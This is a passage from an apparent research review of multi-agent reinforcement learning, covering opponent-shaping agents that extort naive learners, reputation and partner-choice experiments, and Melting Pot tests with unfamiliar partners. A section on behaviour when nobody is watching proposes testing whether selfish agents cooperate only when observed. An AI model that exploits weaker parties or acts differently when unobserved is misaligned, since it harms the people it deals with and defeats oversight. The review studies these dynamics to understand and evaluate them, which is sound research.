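The earlier table of scores shows why. Two fixed extortioners with χ = 3 earn 1 each, but either one could raise its score towards 1.91 by cooperating more. Each agent's extortion thus gives the other a reason to cooperate, and when both are learning, both cooperate more. An unconditional defector would give its partner no such reason, so two learners that start out defecting keep defecting.

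The third experiment put both kinds of partner into one pool. Agents that trained with a mixture of naive learners and each other learned to cooperate, while agents that trained only with each other ended up defecting. Naive learners make it profitable to stop defecting all the time, because an agent that occasionally returns a naive learner's cooperation teaches it to cooperate more. Other shapers then make extortion unprofitable, since they don't give in as easily. In the mixed pool, agents that began as near-certain defectors quickly learned to shape naive learners but took longer to start cooperating in the first round.

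Tit-for-tat is not stable in the mixed pool, because an agent that departs from it slightly can shape naive learners faster. The policies that replaced it still cooperated fully with each other.

Meulemans and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain LOLA. A LOLA agent models its partner as a naive learner that starts from the partner's current policy. If the agent looks only one or two updates ahead, the simulated learner still plays much like the real partner, which is also trying to shape others, and two LOLA agents learn to cooperate. When the agents looked 20 updates ahead, each in effect trained against a naive learner that was easy to shape. This made them better at extorting real naive learners, but two such agents did badly together.

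### Agents with long memories

The exact calculations are possible only in very simple games. For other games, Meulemans and colleagues trained recurrent networks with COALA-PG, a new learning rule that corrects a mistake in how earlier methods assigned credit to actions.

The mistake arises because a naive learner normally plays a batch of games at once and makes one update based on all of them. Suppose the batch has 16 games, and cooperating in one of them lowers the agent's reward by 1 now but makes the partner slightly more cooperative, which later raises the agent's reward by 0.1 in every game. The total gain is 16 × 0.1 = 1.6, so cooperating is worthwhile. The M-FOS rule discourages it because it compares the full loss of 1 with the average later gain of 0.1, whereas COALA-PG compares the loss with the total gain of 1.6.

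In the prisoner's dilemma, each COALA-PG agent played the same partner for 20 episodes of 10 rounds. Three quarters of the partners were naive learners and the rest were other COALA-PG agents. The agents had to work out from play which kind they were facing. They learned to cooperate with each other and to extort the naive learners. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule, or without naive learners in the pool, ended up defecting.

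The researchers repeated this in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup. COALA-PG agents trained with naive learners got the learners to do more of the cleaning and zap less often. The naive learners were exploited in that they did most of the work, but they also earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods. In mixed pools, pairs of COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less than pairs trained by the other methods.

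### Varied partners instead of naive learners

Meulemans and colleagues had to divide the agents into naive learners, which update often, and shapers, which update rarely and watch the others learn. Weis and colleagues showed that this division is unnecessary if agents can adapt to a partner during a single game. All their learning agents were recurrent networks that remembered the whole game so far.

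Each agent played half of its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each outcome of the previous round. The payoffs were again 1, 0, 2 and −1, and a game lasted 100 rounds. The agents got no information about their partner except its moves.

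Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms. One was A2C, a standard method that makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward in a game. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and is more likely to choose the action with the higher predicted reward. The next version of the network also trains on the games this agent plays. Agents of both types learned to cooperate with other learning agents.

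The researchers then took the process apart to test their explanation.

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. Within a single game, it learned to identify the strategy and switch to the best reply, although its network weights no longer changed.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that looks for the best reply to its partner will give in to an extortioner, just as a naive learner does.
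3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each nudged the other towards cooperation within a game, and the weight updates then made the change permanent.

In the second step, the predictive extortioner earned about 0.9 a round, more than its partner but slightly less than it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25, and its irregular play suggested that it had found a peculiar weakness in its frozen partner. In the third step, the predictive agents cooperated reliably. The A2C pairs moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. These results therefore support the explanation well for the predictive agents but only partly for A2C.

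Two further experiments removed the need to work out who the partner was. In one, agents trained only with another learning agent. In the other, they met the same mixed pool as before but learned at the start of each game whether the partner was a fixed strategy, and if so which one. Both changes led to mutual defection.

The second result is more informative because the agents met exactly the same kinds of partner. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can use a separate policy that need not respond to what the partner does early in the game. The partner then cannot influence it and has no reason to try. Baker found something similar in experiments with uncertain preferences, where agents stopped reciprocating once they could learn nothing from each other's behaviour. The first experiment is a little harder to interpret for the predictive agents, because Weis and colleagues also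 replaced the games used to pretrain the network.

The agents also learned to exploit partners by playing against the random strategies. In this game, cooperating with a fixed partner earns more than defecting only if the partner's responsiveness, meaning how much likelier it is to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after the agent defects, exceeds 1/2. If a strategy responded only to the agent's last move, with both probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, one in eight would meet this condition. The real strategies are more complicated, but most of them probably also reward defection. Partway through training, the agents already defected heavily once they had identified a partner as unlike tit-for-tat. They would presumably do the same to a partner that always cooperates, so the cooperation between learning agents is conditional on the partner's ability to respond.

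### A discovered learning rule

A naive learner changes its policy by a fixed formula. Lee and colleagues replaced the formula with a trained network, which they call DUOS. After each match of 20 rounds, the network receives a summary of how often each situation came up, how often the partner cooperated in it, how likely the agent was to cooperate and what the agent earned. The network then outputs how much to raise or lower the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. It has access to the agent's own payoffs but not to the partner's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

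The agent starts with a random policy for each new partner, so everything it learns about playing the game comes from the network. Lee and colleagues trained the network to maximise the agent's payoff over 100 matches. At first, they gave 40% of the training weight to games with a copy, 40% to games with naive learners, and 10% each to games with partners that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. They later added partners trained to exploit DUOS and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

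In the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, DUOS and a naive learner each began by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the fiftieth match, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%, and DUOS was earning 4.39 a round. Over all 50 matches, DUOS averaged 3.96 a round and the naive learner averaged 0.90, which is less than mutual defection pays.

This goes beyond extortion in Press and Dyson's sense. A partner that always cooperates earns 3 when the agent cooperates and 0 when the agent defects, so the agent has to cooperate in more than a third of the rounds for constant cooperation to beat permanent defection. The agent cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds, so the naive learner would have done better to defect.

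To find out what kept the naive learner cooperating, Lee and colleagues reran the matches with the agent's final policy fixed from the start. By the last match, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, and the agent earned 1.37. The learner's cooperation therefore depended on the order in which the agent had changed its policies. Anyone who saw only the last of the original matches might have mistaken the naive learner for an unconditional cooperator.

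DUOS cooperated with a copy of itself in 93.4% of rounds over the 50 matches and in 99.8% towards the end. Separately trained versions of DUOS cooperated with each other about as well. This is less surprising given that, when DUOS played a copy, the training reward was the average of the two players' payoffs, so exploiting a copy could never bring a higher reward than cooperating with it. Lee and colleagues justify the averaging by pointing out that in a symmetric game, two players who use the same rule can each expect to earn that average. Their argument requires no concern for the partner, but it assumes that both players change together, which independent learners cannot count on.

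### The tournament

Lee and colleagues then ran a round-robin tournament in each of five games. The table gives the results for the prisoner's dilemma. The average score excludes matches between a method and a copy of itself, and the last column places each method on a scale from the lowest self-play score (0) to the highest (1).

| Method | Average score | Score with a naive learner | Naive learner's score | Self-play |
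|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 3.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| LOLA | 1.96 | 2.90 | 2.60 | 0.43 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 3.53 | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 3.88 | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| POLA | 1.79 | 3.75 | 1.26 | 0.06 |
| M-FOS, using only past moves | 1.73 | 3.13 | 1.83 | 0.00 |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | 1.08 | 1.93 | 0.62 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | – | – | 0.03 |
| COALA-PG | 1.54 | 2.02 | 1.93 | 0.09 |

Reciprocator, an earlier method, shapes a partner through an added reward tied to the partner's returns. LOLA and POLA had to estimate their partner's policy from its moves, while M-FOS, Reciprocator and the naive learner received that policy directly.

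DUOS had the highest average score, although six of its eight partners outscored it head to head. Tit-for-tat also won Axelrod's tournaments on total score, but it never exploits anyone, whereas much of DUOS's lead came from exploiting the naive learner. Without that pairing, DUOS's average would be about 1.93, compared with 1.83 for LOLA and 1.63 for M-FOS.

Most of the other shapers did poorly with copies of themselves. M-FOS was nearly as good as DUOS at exploiting the naive learner, but in self-play it scored slightly lower than the naive learner did. This version of M-FOS had trained only with naive learners. Lee and colleagues also trained a version using Lu and colleagues' gradual move to self-play, and two of these agents playing each other earned 2.99 a round out of a possible 3. Since the method was the same, the difference must come from the choice of training partners.

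Four methods played all five games. Here each tournament score is relative to the worst (0) and best (1) entrant in that game.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Mean | Mean in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
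| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The self-play column omits matching pennies because the game is zero-sum. SHAPER came second in the tournaments and last in self-play, behind even the naive learner.

In Chicken and Stag Hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, it did not give way to M-FOS and SHAPER, which had learned to drive straight at naive learners, and the players mostly crashed. When DUOS instead used a rule trained on Chicken, it gave way. In a tournament without SHAPER, this raised DUOS's score against M-FOS from 0.11 to 0.98, but it also raised M-FOS's average from 1.60 to 2.31. Giving way was the better response for DUOS in each match, but it increased the others' gains from exploitation.

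The Coin Game version of DUOS did not learn to shape its partner. The game has too many situations to adjust one by one, so the network could only shrink or reverse each part of an ordinary learning update. After training, it left every part almost unchanged, which made DUOS an ordinary selfish learner. It ranked third of five. It had the highest self-play score in this game, but two copies earned only about 0.01 a step, barely above the 0 expected from two players who pick up coins regardless of colour. Lee and colleagues suspect that this kind of update rule is too limited for shaping.

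Before the tournaments, they checked whether they could reproduce each method's published results. Several checks failed:

- LOQA, the shaping method based on a partner's Q-values, reproduced its published policy in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none of three with those in its released code.
- Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs in the prisoner's dilemma. Its authors had released no code for that game, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild it.
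- COALA-PG learned to exploit naive learners, as published, but their reconstruction did not reproduce the cooperation in mixed pools.

They left LOQA and Advantage Alignment out of the tournaments. A few failed runs of rebuilt code don't refute the original results, and Advantage Alignment failed only in the prisoner's dilemma, not in the Coin Game or Commons Harvest. The COALA-PG failure matters more here, because cooperation in mixed pools is central to Meulemans and colleagues' explanation. Their exact calculations and the experiments by Weis and colleagues still support that explanation, but the two research groups overlap.

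### Equals and naive learners

We can compare the prisoner's dilemma results by rescaling them so that mutual defection is 0 and mutual cooperation is 1. Naive learners scored 0.48 with LOLA, −0.05 with DUOS, −0.14 with M-FOS and −0.8 with SHAPER. Agents that had trained with both their equals and naive learners scored close to 1 with each other. The shapers that looked furthest ahead did the most harm to naive learners, but some of them were also among the best partners for each other.

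Shapers cooperate with each other and exploit partners that cannot retaliate effectively. Both behaviours follow from the same objective, because an agent trained on its own payoff takes as much as its partner's learning allows. It can take a great deal from a naive learner, which treats each policy it meets as fixed. It can take much less from another shaper, and the two can do no better than share the gains.

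COALA-PG and DUOS are the clearest examples, because in each, one trained agent showed both behaviours and had to tell its partners apart by their play. For M-FOS, the evidence comes from two separate training runs. None of the studies reports full results for all five partners described at the start. The most important gap is in results for the partner that always cooperates, although the way SHAPER treated a learner that had stopped learning suggests what would happen.

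The evidence for this pattern also comes mostly from very small games. Weis and colleagues used only the prisoner's dilemma, and most of the other results come from two-player games in which a policy consists of a few probabilities. There is less evidence from larger games, and it is less consistent. Naive learners in CleanUp-Lite did more of the work but still benefited from meeting a shaper. In the *Melting Pot* game, they earned about as much as SHAPER when paired with it, and more than M-FOS when paired with M-FOS.

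The games are small partly because training a shaper takes a lot of computation. A shaper is trained on how its partner's learning turns out, so each training example is the partner's entire course of learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS on about 4.2 million of these examples, each 100 matches long. That is feasible when the partner's policy is five numbers. When the partner is a neural network in a simulated world, each example is itself a training run, and Lee and colleagues gave the partner only 16 episodes to learn in their Coin Game experiments.

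## Partners who cannot see a defection or answer it

A selfish agent has a reason to cooperate with a reciprocator only if the reciprocator notices a defection, knows who committed it and can respond. Peysakhovich and Lerer's agent partly got around the first condition by tracking its own rewards instead of its partner's actions. Other experiments vary what agents know about each other, whom they play with and how much they can gain.

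### Anonymous play in Cleanup

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, compared identifiable and anonymous groups of five in Cleanup, using both trained agents and people. The agents did not come to value reputation by themselves. The researchers built the motive in by subtracting a penalty from each agent's reward:

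penalty = α × (how far the agent's cleaning is below the group average) + β × (how far it is above)

With α around 2.7 and β around 0.18, the penalty for falling behind the group is 15 times the penalty for getting ahead by the same amount. The researchers interpret the first penalty as a dislike of having a worse reputation than others, and the second as a dislike of being taken advantage of.

In the identifiable condition, each agent received a running record of how much every group member had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the record left out cleaning done more than nine squares away. The 120 human participants saw players in different colours and a bar for each player's recent cleaning in the identifiable condition. In the anonymous condition, the other players looked alike and participants saw only their own bar.

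| Average per episode | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | People, identifiable | People, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps the group spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 396 | 337 |
| Group's score | 604 | 339 | 1,227 | 982 |
| Turn-taking (1 is full rotation) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Cooperation, measured by cleaning, fell under anonymity by 29% among agents and 15% among people. Some of the remaining cleaning may have been selfish, because cleaning could be the better choice even among defectors, as in the game of Chicken. In the version that people played, a participant who cleaned while the other four mostly free-rode still ate about 150 apples, compared with about 110 when nobody cleaned much.

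Identity matters less to the agents' result than the names of the conditions suggest. The penalty depends only on the group's average, so an agent doesn't need to know who did the cleaning. Anonymity probably mattered because an agent in the orchard could no longer detect cleaning at the far end of the river, and so was penalized less for falling behind. The penalty also doesn't depend on whether anyone can see the agent. A hidden agent that could observe the others would be penalized in the same way, which makes the penalty closer to a motive to conform than to a concern for reputation. The human players did seem to care about being seen. On a seven-point scale, their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one.

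Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later wrote about the same experiment in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, where they describe anonymity as destroying human cooperation. That seems too strong, since people still did 85% as much cleaning when anonymous. They also argue, without testing it, that anonymity would not affect agents that cooperate in Cleanup because of inequity aversion, social value orientation or niceness matching, since none of these motives depends on who the others are. This is plausible for guilt, but less so for envy in Harvest, because an envious agent has to know which players to fine.

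### Choosing whom to play with

An agent that can choose its partners can also respond to a defector by playing with somebody else. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) gave this choice to selfish Q-learners. In each round, every agent saw what all the others had done in their last game, picked one of them and played the prisoner's dilemma with it once. The payoffs were Axelrod's, except that exploiting a cooperator earned 4. An agent could not refuse to play when another agent picked it, so popular agents played several games in a round.

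With random partners, the agents learned to defect. With partner choice, they also defected at first, but the population then changed:

1. After about 2,500 episodes, agents had become better at picking partners who had just cooperated, and they exploited them.
2. From about 5,000 episodes, more agents defected against partners with a defection on record, and exploitation fell steeply.
3. By about 10,000 episodes, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90% of the agents picked as partners had cooperated in their last game.
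4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation and most agents played tit-for-tat.

Losing partners is a punishment in this game because no payoff is below zero. An extra game never lowers an agent's total, and each missed game with a cooperator could have earned the agent 3. But this punishment did not replace retaliation. Agents could not refuse to play a defector, so a defector could always pick a victim, and exploitation declined only once the victims started to retaliate.

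Retaliating also made an agent less likely to be picked as a partner, because the others saw only its last move and could not tell punishment of a defector from ordinary defection. Unconditional cooperators never had this problem, and for part of the training they earned more than the tit-for-tat players whose retaliation was protecting them.

These agents could see everyone's last move, even in games with strangers. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) let each agent remember only the last move that each of the others had made against it.

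| What agents could learn about others | Share of games with mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| Direct experience only | Below 20% |
| Direct experience, with both players learning about partner choice from each game | Above 40% |
| The same, plus one random observer per game | Above 90% |

Cooperation fell sharply even though every victim could identify the agent that had defected against it, and could retaliate or avoid that agent in future. In a population of 30, a defector can probably keep finding partners it has not yet defected against.

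The observer was a third agent that saw both moves and remembered them. This adds little information. If every agent picks one partner per round, an agent on average plays two games and watches one, so it learns of four moves instead of two. Leung and colleagues also let agents use the public record only some of the time. A 30% probability was enough for mutual cooperation to settle at around 85%, even without the improved learning about partner choice.

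### Longer records and names

More information does not always help cooperators. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), Son, Hailes and Musolesi let 32 agents choose partners after seeing each candidate's one, five or ten most recent moves. In half the conditions, agents also saw a number identifying each candidate.

Without the identifying number, the length of the record did not significantly affect the final level of cooperation, but longer records delayed cooperation. An agent that retaliates has some defections on its record, while an unconditional cooperator has hardly any, so defectors could use a longer record to pick partners that would not retaliate. With a record of one move, a retaliator that had just cooperated looked the same as an unconditional cooperator, which made exploitation riskier.

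When agents saw only one past move, adding the number lowered cooperation, and fewer than 30% of games ended in mutual cooperation. When they saw five or ten moves, more than 50% did, and the difference from agents without the number was no longer clear. Son and colleagues' explanation is that cooperators have more to learn. A defector only has to learn to exploit the one agent it keeps choosing, whereas a cooperator that many others choose has to learn to retaliate against each of them separately.

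The Cleanup experiment, whose result looks like the opposite of this one, changed something different. Making players identifiable in Cleanup also gave them a fuller record of what everyone had contributed. Son and colleagues added names to a record that the agents already had, which gave them no new information about anyone's conduct.

In separate experiments, the researchers removed partner choice and placed the agents on networks, where each played with randomly assigned neighbours. Mutual defection was more common when agents had more neighbours. The researchers argue that frequent changes of opponent work like a lower discount factor, because an agent is less likely to face the same strategy again. Defection also increased when rewiring shortened the paths between agents but left the average number of neighbours unchanged, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest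 that defection spread through the population faster in these rewired networks.

### Learning through reputation

If two agents never meet again, the victim of a defection cannot retaliate, so the defector loses out only if third parties treat it worse. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that a reputation mechanism alone was not enough to make reinforcement learners cooperate, but that it could work when combined with an added internal reward.

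Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, attribute this kind of failure to the long route between an action and its consequences. They use a donation game in which a donor sees the recipient's reputation and decides how much to give. The recipient then publicly rates the donor, and later donors see the rating. Their agent learns as follows:

1. It watches the other agents and trains a model of each one, which predicts how much that agent gives to recipients with different reputations and how it rates different donations.
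2. It holds these models fixed and replays recorded sequences of meetings, with the models standing in for the other agents.
3. It calculates how a small change in its own policy would alter the ratings it receives, how those ratings would alter later donations to it, and how much its total reward would change.
4. It adjusts its policy in the direction that raises this total, then collects new games and updates the models.

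Suppose each unit given lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2. An agent that gives 0.1 more loses 0.1. If this raises its rating by 0.08, and a later donor responds by giving 0.04 more, the agent gains 0.08, which is less than it lost. If two later donors respond this way, the agent gains 0.16 and should give more. An ordinary learner would have to discover this from noisy totals at the end of many games.

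The agent uses the same method to learn how to rate others, because its ratings affect how they behave later. In the hardest test, it faced an unconditional defector and a partner that gave more when both its own reputation and the recipient's were good. The agent reached 99% of Lin and colleagues' full-cooperation benchmark payoff. Standard algorithms reached 69% to 80% and learned to give the same amount regardless of the recipient's reputation.

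The researchers then let each agent give to each other agent only once per episode, which left reputation as the only way to answer a defection. In the hardest test, the agent's payoff fell from 99% of the benchmark to about 80%. In simpler tests, it fell from 91% to 70% with opponents that approve of anything done to an agent in bad standing, but stayed at 73% with "Stern Judging" opponents, which disapprove of helping such an agent.

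A reputation system can also allow exploitation. Lin and colleagues tested their method in the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, against two opponents that used Stern Judging. The agent earned 3.62 a round, more than the 3 for steady mutual cooperation, by periodically defecting against partners in good standing before its own rating dropped. Only exploitation pays more than 3, so the agent must have exploited a partner in at least about 31% of rounds. However, it was the only learner, and opponents that were also learning might have prevented this.

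Cooperation can also go unseen. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) describes a task in which an agent can help others by dropping a key, but the others get no sign that it did. The agents struggled to learn which actions had led to their shared success. They succeeded more reliably with a correction that accounted for an agent's own learning.

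### Unequal players

A partner may see a defection and know who is responsible but be too weak to punish it effectively. Suppose the partner responds to a first defection by defecting forever, and the stronger player then gets x a round. The stronger player does at least as well by cooperating if its discount factor is at least 2/(5 − x). If x is 1, the usual payoff for mutual defection, this threshold is 0.5. If x is 2.5, the threshold is 0.8, and if x is 3 or more, no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile. A selfish agent should therefore exploit a sufficiently weak partner, even one that always retaliates.

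The low earners in the Harvest experiments by Demir and colleagues could still zap the high earners, so they were not weak in the sense of being unable to answer a defection. Comparing fairness rewards also cannot show how high earners would treat low earners if every agent were purely selfish.

The closest evidence on that question comes from agents whose partners could not respond at all. In the two-room game by Hughes and colleagues, selfish agents kept their spare apples, which is milder than exploitation. SHAPER exploited a cooperative partner that had stopped learning. These results fit the calculation, but they compare partners that have some ability to respond with partners that have none. A more direct test would train selfish agents in Harvest with equal rewards per apple, gradually weaken one side's beam, and record how the apples are shared and who zaps whom.

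### Behaviour when nobody is watching

The experiments on observation mostly show what agents learn under different conditions, rather than how a trained agent behaves once observation stops. McKee and colleagues trained separate populations of agents for identifiable and anonymous play, and tested each only in the condition it had trained in. Their human participants played in both conditions, with half starting in each, and cleaned less when they were anonymous. The study is therefore evidence that individual people changed their behaviour between conditions, but for agents it is evidence only that different training produced different policies.

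The partner-choice experiments also kept the rules of observation fixed while the agents learned. Testing those agents without observers would be easy but would reveal little. In the experiment by Leung and colleagues, an agent decides whether to cooperate based only on its partner's last remembered move. It cannot detect whether a third agent is watching, so with its learning switched off, it would respond to the same remembered move in the same way with or without an observer. Its continued cooperation would therefore not show that it cared about its partner.

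A better test would train agents in some games with observers and some without, and give them a reliable signal of whether they are being observed. A selfish learner should then cooperate when observed and defect otherwise, at least with partners it is unlikely to meet again. If an agent still cooperated in unobserved games after enough experience of them, reputational incentives could not explain its behaviour.

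## Tests with unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

Most of the experiments so far tested agents with copies of themselves, agents from the same training run, or a few simple strategies. An agent can do well in such tests by relying on habits that only its training partners share. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to test agents with unfamiliar partners. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 simulated worlds and about 85 tests. Agapiou and colleagues later expanded it to more than 50 worlds and 250 tests.

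### How the tests work

Researchers train a group of agents in one of the worlds, using any method. They then freeze the agents' networks and put some of the agents into the same world with bots that the agents did not encounter in training. The agents under test are called focal players, and the bots are called background players. A focal player with a memory can still adapt to a bot during an episode.

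In a resident test, focal players outnumber the bots, which shows whether a group's cooperation survives the arrival of a few strangers. In a visitor test, the bots are in the majority and the focal players have to fit in with them. Some tests have equal numbers of both. A universalization test has no bots. The experimenters fill every place with copies of one trained agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

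Universalization tests are hard for a group whose members have specialised. In Melting Pot's seven-player version of Cleanup, one group earned an average of 188.6 per player when its members played together as in training, but only 13.5 when all seven players were copies of one member.

Leibo and colleagues trained most of the bots with special rewards. To make a bot that cleans only if others clean, they trained a network to follow commands such as "clean" or "eat", changing the command at random moments. During a test, a short script tells the bot to clean while enough other players are cleaning and to eat otherwise. The simplest version requires one other cleaner, and a stricter version requires two.

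The suspicious bot cleans only when two other players are cleaning, so three players have to clean at once, although two is usually the most efficient number. If a focal player sees that there is an extra cleaner and returns to the orchard, the bot leaves too, and the one remaining cleaner cannot keep up with the pollution.

A bot can also seem to cooperate on principle when it has only learned to avoid a penalty. In one version of Commons Harvest, two players have to guard the two entrances to an orchard and trust each other not to strip it. The researchers knew that agents rarely learned this, so they penalised bots in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the orchard. Each bot then guards one entrance and eats only on its own side, which a partner could easily mistake for trustworthiness.

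The bots include unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and several kinds of reciprocator, and in universalization tests the agent plays with copies of itself. These are four of the five partners described at the start. The fifth, the naive learner, is missing because the bots do not learn during a test.

The main score is the average reward of the focal players, called the focal per-capita return. The bots' rewards do not count. To compare results across worlds, the researchers rescale the scores on each test so that the worst entrant gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually a player that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly on that test. For example, when a single agent joined seven cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, the random player scored 1.9, the exploiter 55.7 and an ordinary selfish agent 30.9. The selfish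 agent's normalised score was therefore (30.9 − 1.9)/(55.7 − 1.9), or about 0.54.

This scale is misleading when the exploiter does badly. In Cleanup with three free-riding bots, the exploiter earned nothing, so the best focal group set the top of the scale. That group earned 28.4 per player, about 15% of what it earned without the free-riders. In Commons Harvest with two aggressive bots, the exploiter earned 16.1, the random player 10.1 and one prosocial group 24.5. If the exploiter had set the top of the scale, the prosocial group would have scored 2.4. Advantage Alignment's score of 1.63 in Commons Harvest is on a scale of that kind, so comparing it with rival methods' scores in the same test is more informative than noting that it exceeds 1.

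### What the score rewards

To see which behaviour the focal score favours, suppose six focal players and two bots each meet every other player once in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs, taken from the 2021 version, are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting and 0 for being exploited. Suppose also that the focal players recognise each other and know how the bots will behave. Each cell gives the focal players' average reward, then the bots'.

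| Focal players' rule | Two cooperating bots | Two defecting bots |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 21 / 21 | 15 / 25 |
| Cooperate only with cooperators | 21 / 21 | 17 / 7 |
| Cooperate only with focal players | 23 / 3 | 17 / 7 |
| Defect against everyone | 13 / 3 | 7 / 7 |

If the bots defect, reciprocators score higher than unconditional cooperators. But if the bots cooperate, focal players do best by cooperating with each other and exploiting the bots. This raises the focal players' average score from 21 to 23 and lowers the bots' average from 21 to 3.

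The bots' reward, or background return, can distinguish reciprocity from exploitation when the focal score does not, but only if the bots are willing to cooperate. A defecting bot earns 7 whether the focal players reciprocate or refuse to cooperate with anyone outside their group, so a low background return in that test is not evidence that the focal players behaved badly. Leibo and colleagues proposed the background return as a secondary measure because it may indicate how trained agents would affect people around them.

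The designers openly acknowledged the incentive to exploit cooperators. Leibo and colleagues write that a rational visitor should exploit the cooperators in the test that has seven of them. Agapiou and colleagues explain that a focal player in the Coin Game scores highest with a cooperator by taking coins of both colours. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), which describes an agent built on a language model, similarly gives the best replies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma as defecting against a partner that typically cooperates and cooperating with tit-for-tat. An agent that does both is impressively good at recognising what kind of partner it has, but its score is not evidence that it is a good partner itself.

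Tests with reciprocating bots reward cooperation, although they usually leave some room for exploitation. One bot in the Coin Game retaliates for 150 steps after a focal player has taken three of its coins within any 150 steps, so a focal player could take two coins every 150 steps without provoking it. In a Cleanup test from the second version of Melting Pot, two focal players visit five suspicious reciprocators. Once the visitors have helped to start the cleaning, the bots keep cleaning in response to one another, and Agapiou and colleagues note that the visitors can then safely free-ride.

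Other tests penalise agents that retaliate too readily. In the 2021 version of Melting Pot, some Cleanup bots alternate between cleaning for 250 steps and eating for 250. When these bots eat first, an agent that never forgives a defection would give up on them just before they started cleaning. The best response is to clean while the bots eat and eat while they clean.

### Selfish and prosocial agents among strangers

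Leibo and colleagues used Melting Pot to compare three learning algorithms: A3C, an established method; V-MPO, a newer one; and OPRE, designed for games with several agents. Each algorithm had a selfish version, which trained agents on their own rewards, and a prosocial version, which trained them on the group's average reward. The researchers trained one group per version in each world for a billion steps, but left out the prosocial versions in zero-sum worlds. All the agents had memory, so they could in principle have learned to respond to a bot's behavior.

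Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones. The table shows average rewards for A3C in some of the tests. In the eight-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt used here, players collect tokens representing the two choices, then fire a beam at another player to trigger an exchange. In Territory, players claim resources that give steady rewards.

| Test | Selfish A3C | Prosocial A3C |
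|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, training partners only | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, six agents and two cooperating bots | 10.7 | 13.7 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, six agents and two defecting bots | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, one agent and seven cooperating bots | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| Stag Hunt, training partners only | 29.8 | 26.0 |
| Stag Hunt, one agent and seven hunting bots | 34.2 | 20.9 |
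| Stag Hunt, one agent and seven foraging bots | 28.6 | 6.6 |
| Cleanup, training partners only | 0.0 | 36.9 |
| Cleanup, four agents and three free-riding bots | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Cleanup, six agents and one bot that cleans if another player does | 35.7 | 144.9 |
| Territory (open map), training partners only | 77.3 | 19.7 |

Leibo and colleagues suggest that during training the prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, which left them open to exploitation by defectors. They point to Stag Hunt and to Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players earn something only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. In both games, prosocial A3C and OPRE agents did about as well as selfish ones with their training partners, but much worse with strangers.

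In these two games, the prosocial agents' low scores show that they adapted poorly, but not that the bots profited by exploiting them. A forager in Stag Hunt earns 2 whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing when the partner hunts alone. In Bach or Stravinsky, a bot that insists on its own favourite earns nothing if the agent fails to match it.

In Stag Hunt, the prosocial A3C agent earned 6.6 among foragers, while the selfish one earned 28.6. The prosocial agent probably kept trying to hunt, since foraging would have brought it 2 in every exchange. By Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula, a prosocial agent should forage with a partner that always forages. A reward that favours conditional cooperation was evidently not enough to produce it in a network that had trained only with other prosocial agents.

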